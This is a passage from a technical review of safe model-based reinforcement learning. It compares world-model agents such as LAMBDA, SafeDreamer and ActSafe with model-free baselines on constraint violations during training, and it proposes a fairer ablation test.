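where $U$ is the uncertainty of the sequence and $d_c$ and $d_u$ are the two limits. In the two-route example, suppose the shortcut has an uncertainty of 9, the detour has an uncertainty of 1, and $\lambda_u=1$. The shortcut's reward minus its uncertainty penalty is 5, compared with 9 for the detour, so the planner takes the detour even though the predicted costs are equal. The uncertainty limit can therefore protect the robot from a hazard that the cost head has missed, but it also discourages harmless routes that are merely unfamiliar.

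In a navigation task with a simulated car, evidential uncertainty detected unfamiliar situations much better than normalizing flows and stochastic ensembles, two other ways of measuring uncertainty. On navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, variants of MUARL met the constraint more often and had a lower cumulative cost than model-free and other model-based methods. The abstract gives no figures for these gains, and a single variant may not have produced all of them. The tests covered only navigation, so they don't show how well the method would work on a robot arm or a walking robot, whose movements are harder to predict.

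*Learning from World Feedback* provides evidence against this approach. In its control experiments, penalizing uncertainty in predicted movements raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. One possible reason is that unfamiliar places are not necessarily dangerous, so the penalty may steer the robot away from an open area it has rarely visited and towards a familiar gap between two obstacles. If each rate comes from 200 episodes, the number used in another of the paper's comparisons, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The result is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not prove that such penalties are generally harmful. The paper's proposed replacements include the shortest distance measured by lidar and the time to collision, which measure danger more directly but work only for hazards that the sensors can detect.

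*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) also uses the world model's uncertainty as a constraint, but in a filter that can override any policy's actions. Both methods assume that uncertainty is high where the model is wrong, which Berger and colleagues question.

### ActSafe: staying safe from the first episode

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, prove that an agent can satisfy its constraint throughout learning under certain assumptions. The main ones are:

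- The agent starts with at least one policy that satisfies the constraint.
- It knows the reward and cost functions and has to learn only how the state changes.
- The state changes and the cost are smooth, so a small change in state or action has a limited effect. The noise is Gaussian.
- The agent has calibrated error bounds that contain the true dynamics everywhere with high probability. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, can provide them if the dynamics are regular enough.

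ActSafe keeps a set of policies that it can show to be safe. For each policy, it calculates the highest cost under any model within the error bounds. It can add a new policy that is similar enough to one in the set that the known policy's highest cost, plus the largest possible difference between the two policies' costs, stays within the limit. If the limit is 25 and the known policy's highest possible cost is 18, the difference can be up to 7. If more data reduce that highest possible cost to 12, the difference can be up to 13.

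The agent therefore begins by exploring instead of pursuing reward. In each episode, it runs whichever policy in the safe set has the most uncertain outcome. The new data tighten the error bounds, which allows more policies into the set. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost of every policy the agent runs is within the limit. This is much stronger than the guarantee for a Lagrange multiplier updated from real cost, which covers only the average over training. Individual episodes can still exceed the limit, because the theorem bounds only expected cost. The theorem also guarantees that the final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach by expanding the set in this way. The agent may never find the best policy overall if that policy is too different from every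 safe policy it can reach.

The theorem is also impractical for long episodes, because the number of exploration episodes it requires grows with the sixth power of the episode length. For 1,000 steps, this contributes a factor of $10^{18}$. The agent may need far fewer episodes in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Safety Gym's usual cost also violates the smoothness assumption, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard.

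In two small control tasks, Pendulum and CartPole, ActSafe with a Gaussian process incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration, while a version without pessimism did. The two versions differ only in their pessimism about safety, so this comparison isolates its effect better than LAMBDA's ablation does, though in much simpler tasks.

### What carries over to images

For camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with several recurrent state-space models. The agent still requires their highest predicted cost to stay within the limit, and still explores where they disagree. But it has no calibrated error bounds, so the guarantee no longer applies. A few neural networks can all be wrong in the same way, as can LAMBDA's five samples.

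The image-based agent also uses a log barrier in place of a Lagrange multiplier. The barrier adds $\eta\ln(d-J_c)$ to the objective, which gives cost an effective weight of $\eta/(d-J_c)$. With $\eta=0.1$ and a limit $d$ of 25, the weight is 0.01 when the predicted cost $J_c$ is 15, 0.1 when it is 24 and 1 when it is 24.9. The weight therefore rises before the agent reaches the limit, whereas a basic Lagrange multiplier rises only after a violation. The barrier works only if the policy's predicted cost is already below the limit, and it can't correct a prediction that is too low.

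LAMBDA also lacks an initial safe policy. As and colleagues consider it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained neural network and no prior knowledge, so the agent first collects 200,000 steps without a safety penalty. If this warm-up had the same average cost as LAMBDA's training on the SG6 tasks, 0.036 per step, it would include 7,200 unsafe steps. The warm-up makes up less than 5% of the total data, and As and colleagues present it as a stand-in for training in a controlled setting. An agent without such a setting would commit these violations in the real world.

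In Safety Gym tests with the Point robot and ten runs per agent, ActSafe violated its constraint much less than LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and the model-free method CPO. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, which As and colleagues suggest may be due to its caution. LAMBDA also takes the highest cost estimate from several models, so this kind of pessimism can't explain the whole difference between them. ActSafe's log barrier and separate exploration phase are other possible explanations.

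### Starting from recorded data

An agent can avoid some early violations by learning its world model from existing recordings. SafeDojo pretrained its world model on recorded trajectories from a simulator, so it still needed unsafe experience but collected it in simulation.

*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) extends this approach to online learning. It pretrains three components for robot manipulation: a task policy, a recovery policy and a world model with a head that predicts constraint violations. During online learning, only the task policy changes, while the other two guide its exploration and help it avoid failures. Failure data are scarce at this stage, and keeping the recovery policy and world model fixed prevents a few new recordings from degrading them. However, the world model then can't learn about dangers missing from the original recordings.

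Recordings from careful operators may contain no violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this case with PROCO, a method that learns from the recordings how the environment changes and uses a large language model to turn a written description of unsafe states into a cautious cost function. It can then identify states that are safe now but will inevitably lead to a violation, such as a robot moving too fast to stop before a wall. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks with few or no recorded violations, adding PROCO to existing offline algorithms reduced violations. PROCO comes closest to supplying the prior knowledge that the LAMBDA paper called for, but it can protect the robot only from dangers included in the written description.

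People can also judge imagined trajectories. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, ReQueST, that learns a world model from recordings without rewards and then uses people's assessments of trajectories the model generates. A person can label an imagined collision as bad without anyone causing a real one, provided the model can generate a realistic collision.

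Training entirely offline makes the model's errors harder to correct. *World Models* explains that errors can grow quickly when imagined rollouts reach situations the recordings don't cover. An offline agent discovers such errors only after deployment, whereas an online agent eventually discovers them by acting during training.

A better search doesn't correct errors in predicted cost. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026), the planner starts from a sampled plan and improves it step by step through local optimisation under a learned safety constraint. In the main comparison on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it had fewer violations than planners that drew 128 times as many samples, but the difference was not statistically significant. The planner also reports either that its plan satisfies the constraint or that it found no acceptable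 plan nearby. This is useful to an operator, but the check applies to the plan inside the model, so a plan through a hazard the model missed would pass.

### The price of pessimism

Pessimism can reduce reward. In Pendulum, ActSafe stayed safe but ended with less reward than the less cautious agents. Pessimism can also slow exploration, since an agent that avoids every route with a high cost estimate never learns which of those estimates are wrong.

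ActSafe reduces this problem by gathering information using only policies it estimates to be safe. In three Safety Gym tasks with sparse rewards, it did much better than a version that pursued only reward, and it violated the constraint only once. A cautious agent can therefore still explore, but it has to use some of its early episodes to learn about its surroundings instead of earning reward.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a violation is. Suppose the designer counts each unsafe step as a loss of 0.2 units of reward, and the agent is unsure whether the shortcut is dangerous. If it is dangerous, one trial adds 55 unsafe steps, a loss of 11 units, and gains 4 units of reward, for a net loss of 7. If it is safe, the agent can use it to gain 4 units in every later episode. With 300 episodes left, trying the shortcut once has a positive expected value unless the probability of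 danger is above 99%.

A pessimistic agent would refuse to try, which would be a mistake if reward and violations are weighted this way. That weighting makes sense in a simulator, where a violation harms nobody. On a physical robot, one collision may injure a person, and no later reward makes up for that. Pessimism is then worth the lost reward, but only if at least one of the agent's models predicts the collision.

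## Do world-model agents violate constraints less during training?

A collision by a physical robot does as much harm during training as after it. Practice in a world model should reduce collisions during training, but most published results measure only the finished policy's behavior.

### Evaluation cost, cost rate and total training cost

As and colleagues measure evaluation cost by pausing learning, running ten test episodes of 1,000 steps and averaging their cost. The cost rate excludes these episodes. It is the total cost the agent incurs during training divided by the number of training steps.

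An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose agent A trains for 1,000 episodes, with 80 unsafe steps in each of the first 300 episodes and 10 in each later one. Agent B trains for 10,000 episodes, with 80 unsafe steps in each of the first 500 episodes and 20 in each later one.

| Measure | Agent A, 1 million steps | Agent B, 10 million steps | Agent B, first million steps |
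|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation cost | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost rate | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| Total training cost | 31,000 | 230,000 | 50,000 |

Agent A is at least as safe as agent B in every episode, but agent B has the lower cost rate over its whole run because its early violations are averaged with nine million later steps. Cost rates are therefore comparable only between runs of equal length. Total cost has the opposite bias, since a longer run adds cost even when the policy stays within its limit.

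### LAMBDA against the model-free baselines

As and colleagues compared LAMBDA with TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which enforces the constraint within each policy update instead of learning a multiplier. To average over the six SG6 tasks, they divided each agent's reward and cost rate by those of an unconstrained PPO agent. For evaluation cost, they counted only the part above the limit of 25 and divided it by PPO's excess, so a score of zero means the agent met the limit.

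| Agent | Reward | Evaluation cost above the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | 1.526 | 0 | 0.466 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.399 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.011 | 0.082 | 0.407 |
| CPO | 0.697 | 0.389 | 0.642 |

LAMBDA's average cost rate was 17% higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's and 14% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. It was therefore no safer per training step than these two Lagrangian baselines, although it was safer than CPO. The LAMBDA paper describes the agent's cost rate as similar to the baselines'.

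LAMBDA did better at evaluation, where it was the only agent to meet the limit in all six tasks, but some of the margins are small. TRPO-Lagrangian missed the limit in PointGoal1 with a score of 0.004. If the unconstrained PPO agent's final cost was close to its training average of 70 per episode, TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by only about 0.2 unsafe steps. LAMBDA's costs in CarGoal1, PointButton1 and PointPush1 were between 21 and 24. If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 30, an average over ten episodes has a standard error of 9.5, which is too imprecise to establish that the true average is below 25.

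The average reward depends heavily on DoggoGoal1, where LAMBDA scored 5.4 and the baselines scored below zero. Without that task, LAMBDA's average is 0.75, about twice TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.38 but less than the 0.98 of CPO, which broke the limit in every task.

PointGoal2 is the clearest exception to the pattern in cost rates. LAMBDA's normalised rate there was 0.229, compared with 0.304 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.349 for PPO-Lagrangian. LAMBDA also earned 90% of the unconstrained agent's reward, while the two baselines earned 12% and 9%, so it didn't lower its rate by avoiding the task. Both baselines were still over the limit when training ended, so their long runs had fewer safe steps to dilute the early violations than in tasks where they settled within the limit.

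LAMBDA's rate was also slightly lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's in PointPush1 (0.309 compared with 0.315). However, LAMBDA failed to learn that task, so the lower rate is not a success.

### From rates to totals

The totals look very different. In PointGoal1, LAMBDA's raw cost rate was 0.034 and its normalised rate was 0.483, so the unconstrained PPO agent had a rate of $0.034/0.483\approx0.0704$. TRPO-Lagrangian's normalised rate of 0.405 then corresponds to a raw rate of $0.405\times0.0704\approx0.0285$. Multiplying by the number of training steps gives

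$$\text{LAMBDA: }0.034\times1{,}000{,}000=34{,}000,\qquad\text{TRPO-Lagrangian: }0.0285\times10{,}000{,}000=285{,}000.$$

The same calculation for all six tasks uses 1 million steps for LAMBDA in the three Goal tasks with the Point and Car robots, and 2 million in the other three. For TRPO-Lagrangian, it uses 10 million steps in every task except DoggoGoal1, where it uses 100 million.

| Task | LAMBDA: cost per 1,000 steps | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost per 1,000 steps | LAMBDA: total | TRPO-Lagrangian: total | Ratio of totals |
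|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 34 | 28.5 | 34,000 | 285,000 | 8.4 |
| PointGoal2 | 43 | 57.1 | 43,000 | 571,000 | 13.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 36 | 26.7 | 36,000 | 267,000 | 7.4 |
| PointPush1 | 17 | 17.3 | 34,000 | 173,000 | 5.1 |
| PointButton1 | 38 | 28.1 | 76,000 | 281,000 | 3.7 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 46 | 37.3 | 92,000 | 3,728,000 | 40.5 |

These ratios depend on the baselines' step counts, which the LAMBDA paper reports inconsistently. According to one sentence in the main text, the results for all methods come from 1 or 2 million steps. The caption of the learning curves gives 10 million steps for the baselines and 100 million for DoggoGoal1, following the Safety Gym benchmark's protocol. The caption is more likely to be right, because As and colleagues count in an appendix how many steps the baselines needed to match LAMBDA's final reward, which required runs longer than LAMBDA's. If the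 shorter count were correct, TRPO-Lagrangian's total in PointGoal1 would be 28,500, less than LAMBDA's.

Even with the longer count, the eightfold difference in PointGoal1 compares whole training runs with different numbers of steps. A policy that stays exactly at the limit of 25 accumulates a cost of 250,000 in 10 million steps, so the constraint allows most of TRPO-Lagrangian's 285,000. Subtracting the allowed cost from both totals leaves a net excess of 35,000 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 9,000 for LAMBDA, a ratio of about four.

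We also can't determine from the published averages how much cost TRPO-Lagrangian incurred in its first million steps. If it spent its last 9 million steps exactly at the limit, those steps account for 225,000 of its total cost, and the first million account for the remaining 60,000, nearly twice LAMBDA's figure. If its cost rate was constant instead, the first million steps account for 28,500, slightly less than LAMBDA's figure. The first case is more plausible because a new policy usually starts out unsafe, but confirming it would require measuring the cost of the first million steps directly.

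Comparing whole runs still makes sense if the aim is a policy that earns a certain reward. TRPO-Lagrangian finished PointGoal1 with less than half of LAMBDA's reward after ten times as many steps, so stopping it after 1 million steps would probably have left a much less capable policy. As and colleagues found that the baselines needed substantially more steps to match LAMBDA in most tasks. This supports the claim that LAMBDA reaches a given reward with fewer total violations, although its training wasn't safer per step.

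### SafeDreamer's 94.3% reduction

Huang and colleagues report that BSRP-Lag had 94.3% lower cost than LAMBDA. They measured cost by evaluating the trained policies after 2 million training steps, with five runs per experiment, so the figure doesn't measure how many violations either agent committed while learning.

It may not describe the reduction in unsafe steps either. Huang and colleagues normalise their results following the Safety Gym protocol. The LAMBDA paper cites the same protocol, and its version counts only cost above the limit. If the SafeDreamer comparison uses the same formula, then with a limit of 2, a drop in cost from 10 to 2.5 counts as a drop from 8 to 0.5. The reported reduction would be 94%, although the robot spends only 75% fewer steps in hazards.

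The SafeDreamer paper also plots the cost rate, but gives no numerical values for it. Each point on such a curve is an average over all the steps so far. Suppose an agent has 50 unsafe steps per 1,000 for its first 200,000 steps and none afterwards. Its total stays at 10,000 unsafe steps, but its cost rate falls from 0.050 to 0.010 after 1 million steps and 0.005 after 2 million, only because the same total is divided by more steps.

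Huang and colleagues list cost rate among their three metrics but don't use it to rank agents. They first check whether an agent meets the limit, then compare reward, and finally compare how quickly the episode cost converges. Two agents that become safe after 200,000 steps would tie on convergence speed, even if one had taken 4,000 unsafe steps by then and the other 20,000.

Huang and colleagues also state that SafeDreamer behaved safely from the beginning of training in Safety-Gymnasium. Supporting that claim requires the total number of constraint violations during training, particularly because the agent first fills its replay buffer using a random policy.

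Model-free methods appear in only two of the paper's Safety-Gymnasium comparisons, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 with sensor vectors. There, the model-free agents lowered their cost but earned little reward, and SafeDreamer achieved both lower cost and higher reward. However, the baselines had a cost limit of 2, while SafeDreamer had a limit of zero. The comparisons on the five image-based tasks include no model-free method, so a lower cost there can't show an advantage over model-free learning.

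For the image-based tasks, Huang and colleagues reran LAMBDA and Safe SLAC with a limit of 2, whereas the original papers used 25. They repeated each action four times instead of twice because they found that this helped both LAMBDA and SafeDreamer. But they kept LAMBDA's original starting multiplier and penalty, which its designers recommend tuning first for other safety tasks. LAMBDA might have performed better if these had been tuned for the much stricter limit. Hogewind and colleagues published only evaluation costs for Safe SLAC, so their paper doesn't provide the missing evidence about training.

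### MBPPO-Lagrangian: the same algorithm with a model

A world model can reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs even without a latent space. *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (Jayant and Bhatnagar, 2022) introduced MBPPO-Lagrangian, in which several neural networks predict the next sensor vector directly. Each network starts from different random weights and outputs a mean and a variance, so the predictions reflect both the randomness of the environment and the differences between the networks. The agent collects real episodes, trains the networks on them, and then runs PPO-Lagrangian on imagined rollouts.

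Jayant and Bhatnagar's agent allows an unusually direct comparison with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian because both use the same kind of policy update and multiplier. The main difference is whether the experience comes from a learned model. Jayant and Bhatnagar report that their agent was about three to four times as sample-efficient on Safety Gym and had about 60% fewer cumulative violations.

If both figures compare training runs that end at the same level of performance, the agent may have been less safe per step than the baseline. With a quarter to a third of the baseline's steps and the same cost rate, violations would fall by 67% to 75%. A fall of only 60% implies a cost rate 20% to 60% higher than the baseline's. As with LAMBDA, the whole reduction would then come from the shorter run. If the 60% instead compares equal numbers of steps, the model made each training step much safer.

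*Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) also uses model-generated data to speed up constrained learning. On simulated locomotion tasks, its agent matched model-free performance with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and satisfied the constraint about as well. If both agents incurred the same cost per sample, this would reduce the total cost during training by 90% to 95%. Their rates could differ, though, because two agents that end at the same cost may have incurred very different costs early in training.

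Short imagined rollouts miss much of an episode's cost, so Jayant and Bhatnagar add a tuned setting to compensate. When Huang and colleagues reran MBPPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 2, its reward stopped rising once its cost was fairly low.

### An independent test with equal steps

The SPOWL paper by Latyshev and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison for SafeDreamer. They ran SafeDreamer and several model-free methods for 5 million steps each, all with sensor vectors. They ran PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 2 and 25, and CPO and CVPO with a limit of 25. CVPO (constrained variational policy optimisation) is model-free but, unlike PPO and CPO, reuses old experience.

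The table gives the cost per 1,000 training steps. It omits AntGoal1, where SafeDreamer couldn't start collecting data.

| Task | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 2 | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25 | CPO, limit 25 | CVPO, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 36.1 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| PointGoal2 | 22.1 | 39.7 | 57.0 | 35.4 | 39.1 |
| PointPush1 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 25.3 |
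| PointButton1 | 15.9 | 39.5 | 39.2 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 12.7 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 28.3 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 37.6 | 22.4 | 33.2 |

In the five tasks with the Point and Car robots, SafeDreamer's average cost was 14.8, compared with 27.0 for PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2, or 45% less cost per step. Because the runs were equally long, SafeDreamer's total cost was also 45% lower, at about 74,000 per task compared with 135,000.

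In most of these results, the agent didn't get its low cost rate by barely moving. SafeDreamer earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 in four of the five tasks: 12.0 against 8.5 in PointGoal1, 5.2 against 1.8 in PointGoal2, 12.5 against 1.5 in PointPush1 and 6.6 against 3.5 in CarGoal1. The exception is PointButton1, where neither agent made real progress. SPOWL also had a lower cost rate than this baseline in all five tasks, and earned far more reward.

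The advantage disappears in DoggoGoal1, where SafeDreamer's cost rate was slightly higher than that of PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2. Neither agent learned to reach the goal.

Tightening PPO-Lagrangian's cost limit from 25 to 2 lowered its average cost across the five tasks from 38.9 to 27.0 per 1,000 steps, without any world model. SafeDreamer's average cost was 62% lower than that of PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25, but a stricter limit alone could account for about half of that difference. SafeDreamer's limit in this rerun is uncertain, though it was zero if Latyshev and colleagues used the original settings for sensor vectors.

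A world model doesn't make training safe unless the agent also has a constraint. TD-MPC2, the planning agent without a constraint, had a cost of 51.5 per 1,000 steps in PointGoal1 and 164.1 in PointGoal2. It quickly learned to collect reward, and the fastest routes led through hazards.

### Other explanations for the difference

Several differences besides the world model could explain SafeDreamer's lower cost. For example, the original SafeDreamer calculates cost from sensor readings using a rule supplied by the designer, whereas PPO-Lagrangian has to learn which readings lead to cost by incurring it. If Latyshev and colleagues kept this rule, the 45% reduction includes the benefit of knowing the cost function in advance.

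In LAMBDA's comparison, the baselines have the advantage of using lidar, while LAMBDA uses camera images. LAMBDA's results would plausibly be even better with equal observations, especially in PointPush1, where the box hid the goal from the camera. The limited view is a weaker explanation for LAMBDA's cost rate in tasks it learned well, because nobody has measured how much of that cost came from it.

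Sensor changes may also affect the SafeDreamer results. Besides adding the rear camera, Huang and colleagues changed the sensor vector to make it easier for a model to learn. Every method in a comparison received the same inputs, but a vector that makes the next state easy to predict may not be the best input for an agent that never predicts it. Running the model-free agents on both vectors would show whether the change put them at a disadvantage.

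The baselines' settings may matter as much as their inputs. Huang and colleagues enlarged the model-free networks from two layers of 64 units to four layers of 512 to bring them closer in size to SafeDreamer's, but larger networks may need different learning rates. They also started PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier at 0.001 and MBPPO-Lagrangian's at 1, so MBPPO-Lagrangian penalises cost more heavily from the first update. The starting multiplier strongly affected cost in the CA-MAMBA experiments, so it could also explain a difference in early violations that looks like an effect of the world model.

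The ranking of two baselines can reverse depending on how a research group runs them. In the LAMBDA paper, CPO had a much higher average cost rate than PPO-Lagrangian. In the results of Latyshev and colleagues, CPO had a lower rate than PPO-Lagrangian with the same limit in all seven tasks. The two papers differed in benchmark version, run length and how they adapted PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier. A world-model agent that beats PPO-Lagrangian in one paper might therefore not beat a well-tuned CPO in another.

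World-model agents also learn more from each real step. With its usual settings, LAMBDA replays 160 recorded steps for every new one. SafeDreamer lists a training ratio of 512, which in Dreamer agents is the number of replayed steps per real step. Model-free agents that reuse old data can also make many updates per real step, so the extra updates and the imagined rollouts need separate tests, even if learning more from each step is arguably the purpose of a world model.

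Results from CVPO, which reuses old data, tentatively suggest that data reuse isn't enough to produce SafeDreamer's low cost rate, although CVPO's limit was also much looser than SafeDreamer's. In the five Point and Car tasks, CVPO's average cost was 31.6 per 1,000 steps, 19% below PPO-Lagrangian's with the same limit. CPO, which doesn't reuse old data, averaged 30.8.

Reported training cost can leave out violations that occurred while **warm-up data** was being collected. If an agent starts from an existing dataset, as LAMBDA can, the violations in that dataset don't appear in its cost rate. Jayant and Bhatnagar criticise the earlier planner by Liu and colleagues for its many episodes of random data collection, which would be risky in the real world. If a paper reports a total cost of 34,000 but omits a warm-up cost of 3,000, the true total is 9% higher than reported. If the reported total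 is 10,000, the same omission makes the true total 30% higher.

Small numbers of runs add further uncertainty, but not equally to each measure. An evaluation cost based on ten episodes can change a lot from one test to the next. A cost rate over 1 million steps averages about 1,000 episodes, so most of that noise cancels. Differences between training runs remain, because one run may reach a safe policy earlier than another. In the rerun by Latyshev and colleagues, the reported spread of SafeDreamer's cost rate was 10% of the average in PointGoal1 and 27% in DoggoGoal1. The 28% gap between SafeDreamer and PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 in PointGoal1 is larger than this spread, but the 4% gap in DoggoGoal1 is far too small to indicate a difference.

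### A fair test

Most published comparisons change the whole agent at once. A better test would start with a model-free agent and add one part of a world-model agent at a time, while keeping the observations, cost limit and number of real environment steps the same.

| Version | How the agent learns and acts | What the comparison with the previous version measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The actor and critics learn from raw observations in a replay buffer | – |
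| 2 | An encoder supplies the latent state to the actor and critics | The effect of a better representation |
| 3 | The actor and critics also train on imagined rollouts | The effect of practice in imagination |
| 4 | The agent also searches over imagined action sequences before each real step | The effect of online planning |

All four versions should learn the cost from recorded steps, without a rule from the designer. Each should update its multiplier from the real cost of complete episodes, with the same starting value and update rule. The limit then means the same thing for every version, which it wouldn't if some compared it with imagined returns over 15 steps.

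Giving all versions the same number of updates per real step isolates the effect of the training data's source, but it might hold back the version that benefits most from extra updates. The researchers could therefore run two comparisons, one with equal updates and one using the best number for each version, chosen on a separate task. They should also tune the learning rates on that task, with the same number of trials per version.

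Every agent should begin with the same recorded warm-up, and the warm-up's cost should count towards each agent's total. The researchers would then record cumulative cost, reward and evaluation cost at regular intervals up to 5 million steps. This would let them compare the agents' cumulative costs at equal numbers of steps, and also at the point where each agent first reaches a chosen reward within the cost limit. If an agent never reaches that point, its total at the end of the run is only a lower bound on the cumulative cost of reaching it.

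*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) plots the policy's reward against the total number of safety violations, averaged over five runs per algorithm. This kind of graph is suitable because a reader can choose an acceptable number of violations and see which agent earns the most reward at that number. The paper also includes a version of its own agent with the safety penalty set to zero, which separates the effect of the penalty from that of the model. Running versions 1 and 3 with the multiplier fixed at zero would separate these effects here.

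The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If the cost rate varies between runs by 15% of its average, about nine runs per version give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference at the usual 5% significance level. Four versions on three tasks would then take 108 runs. A run of 5 million steps takes between 51 and 67 hours at the speeds Hogewind and colleagues measured for Safe SLAC and LAMBDA, so eight graphics processors could finish the runs in about five weeks. The planning version would take longer, and the comparison with tuned update counts and the runs without a multiplier would add to the total.
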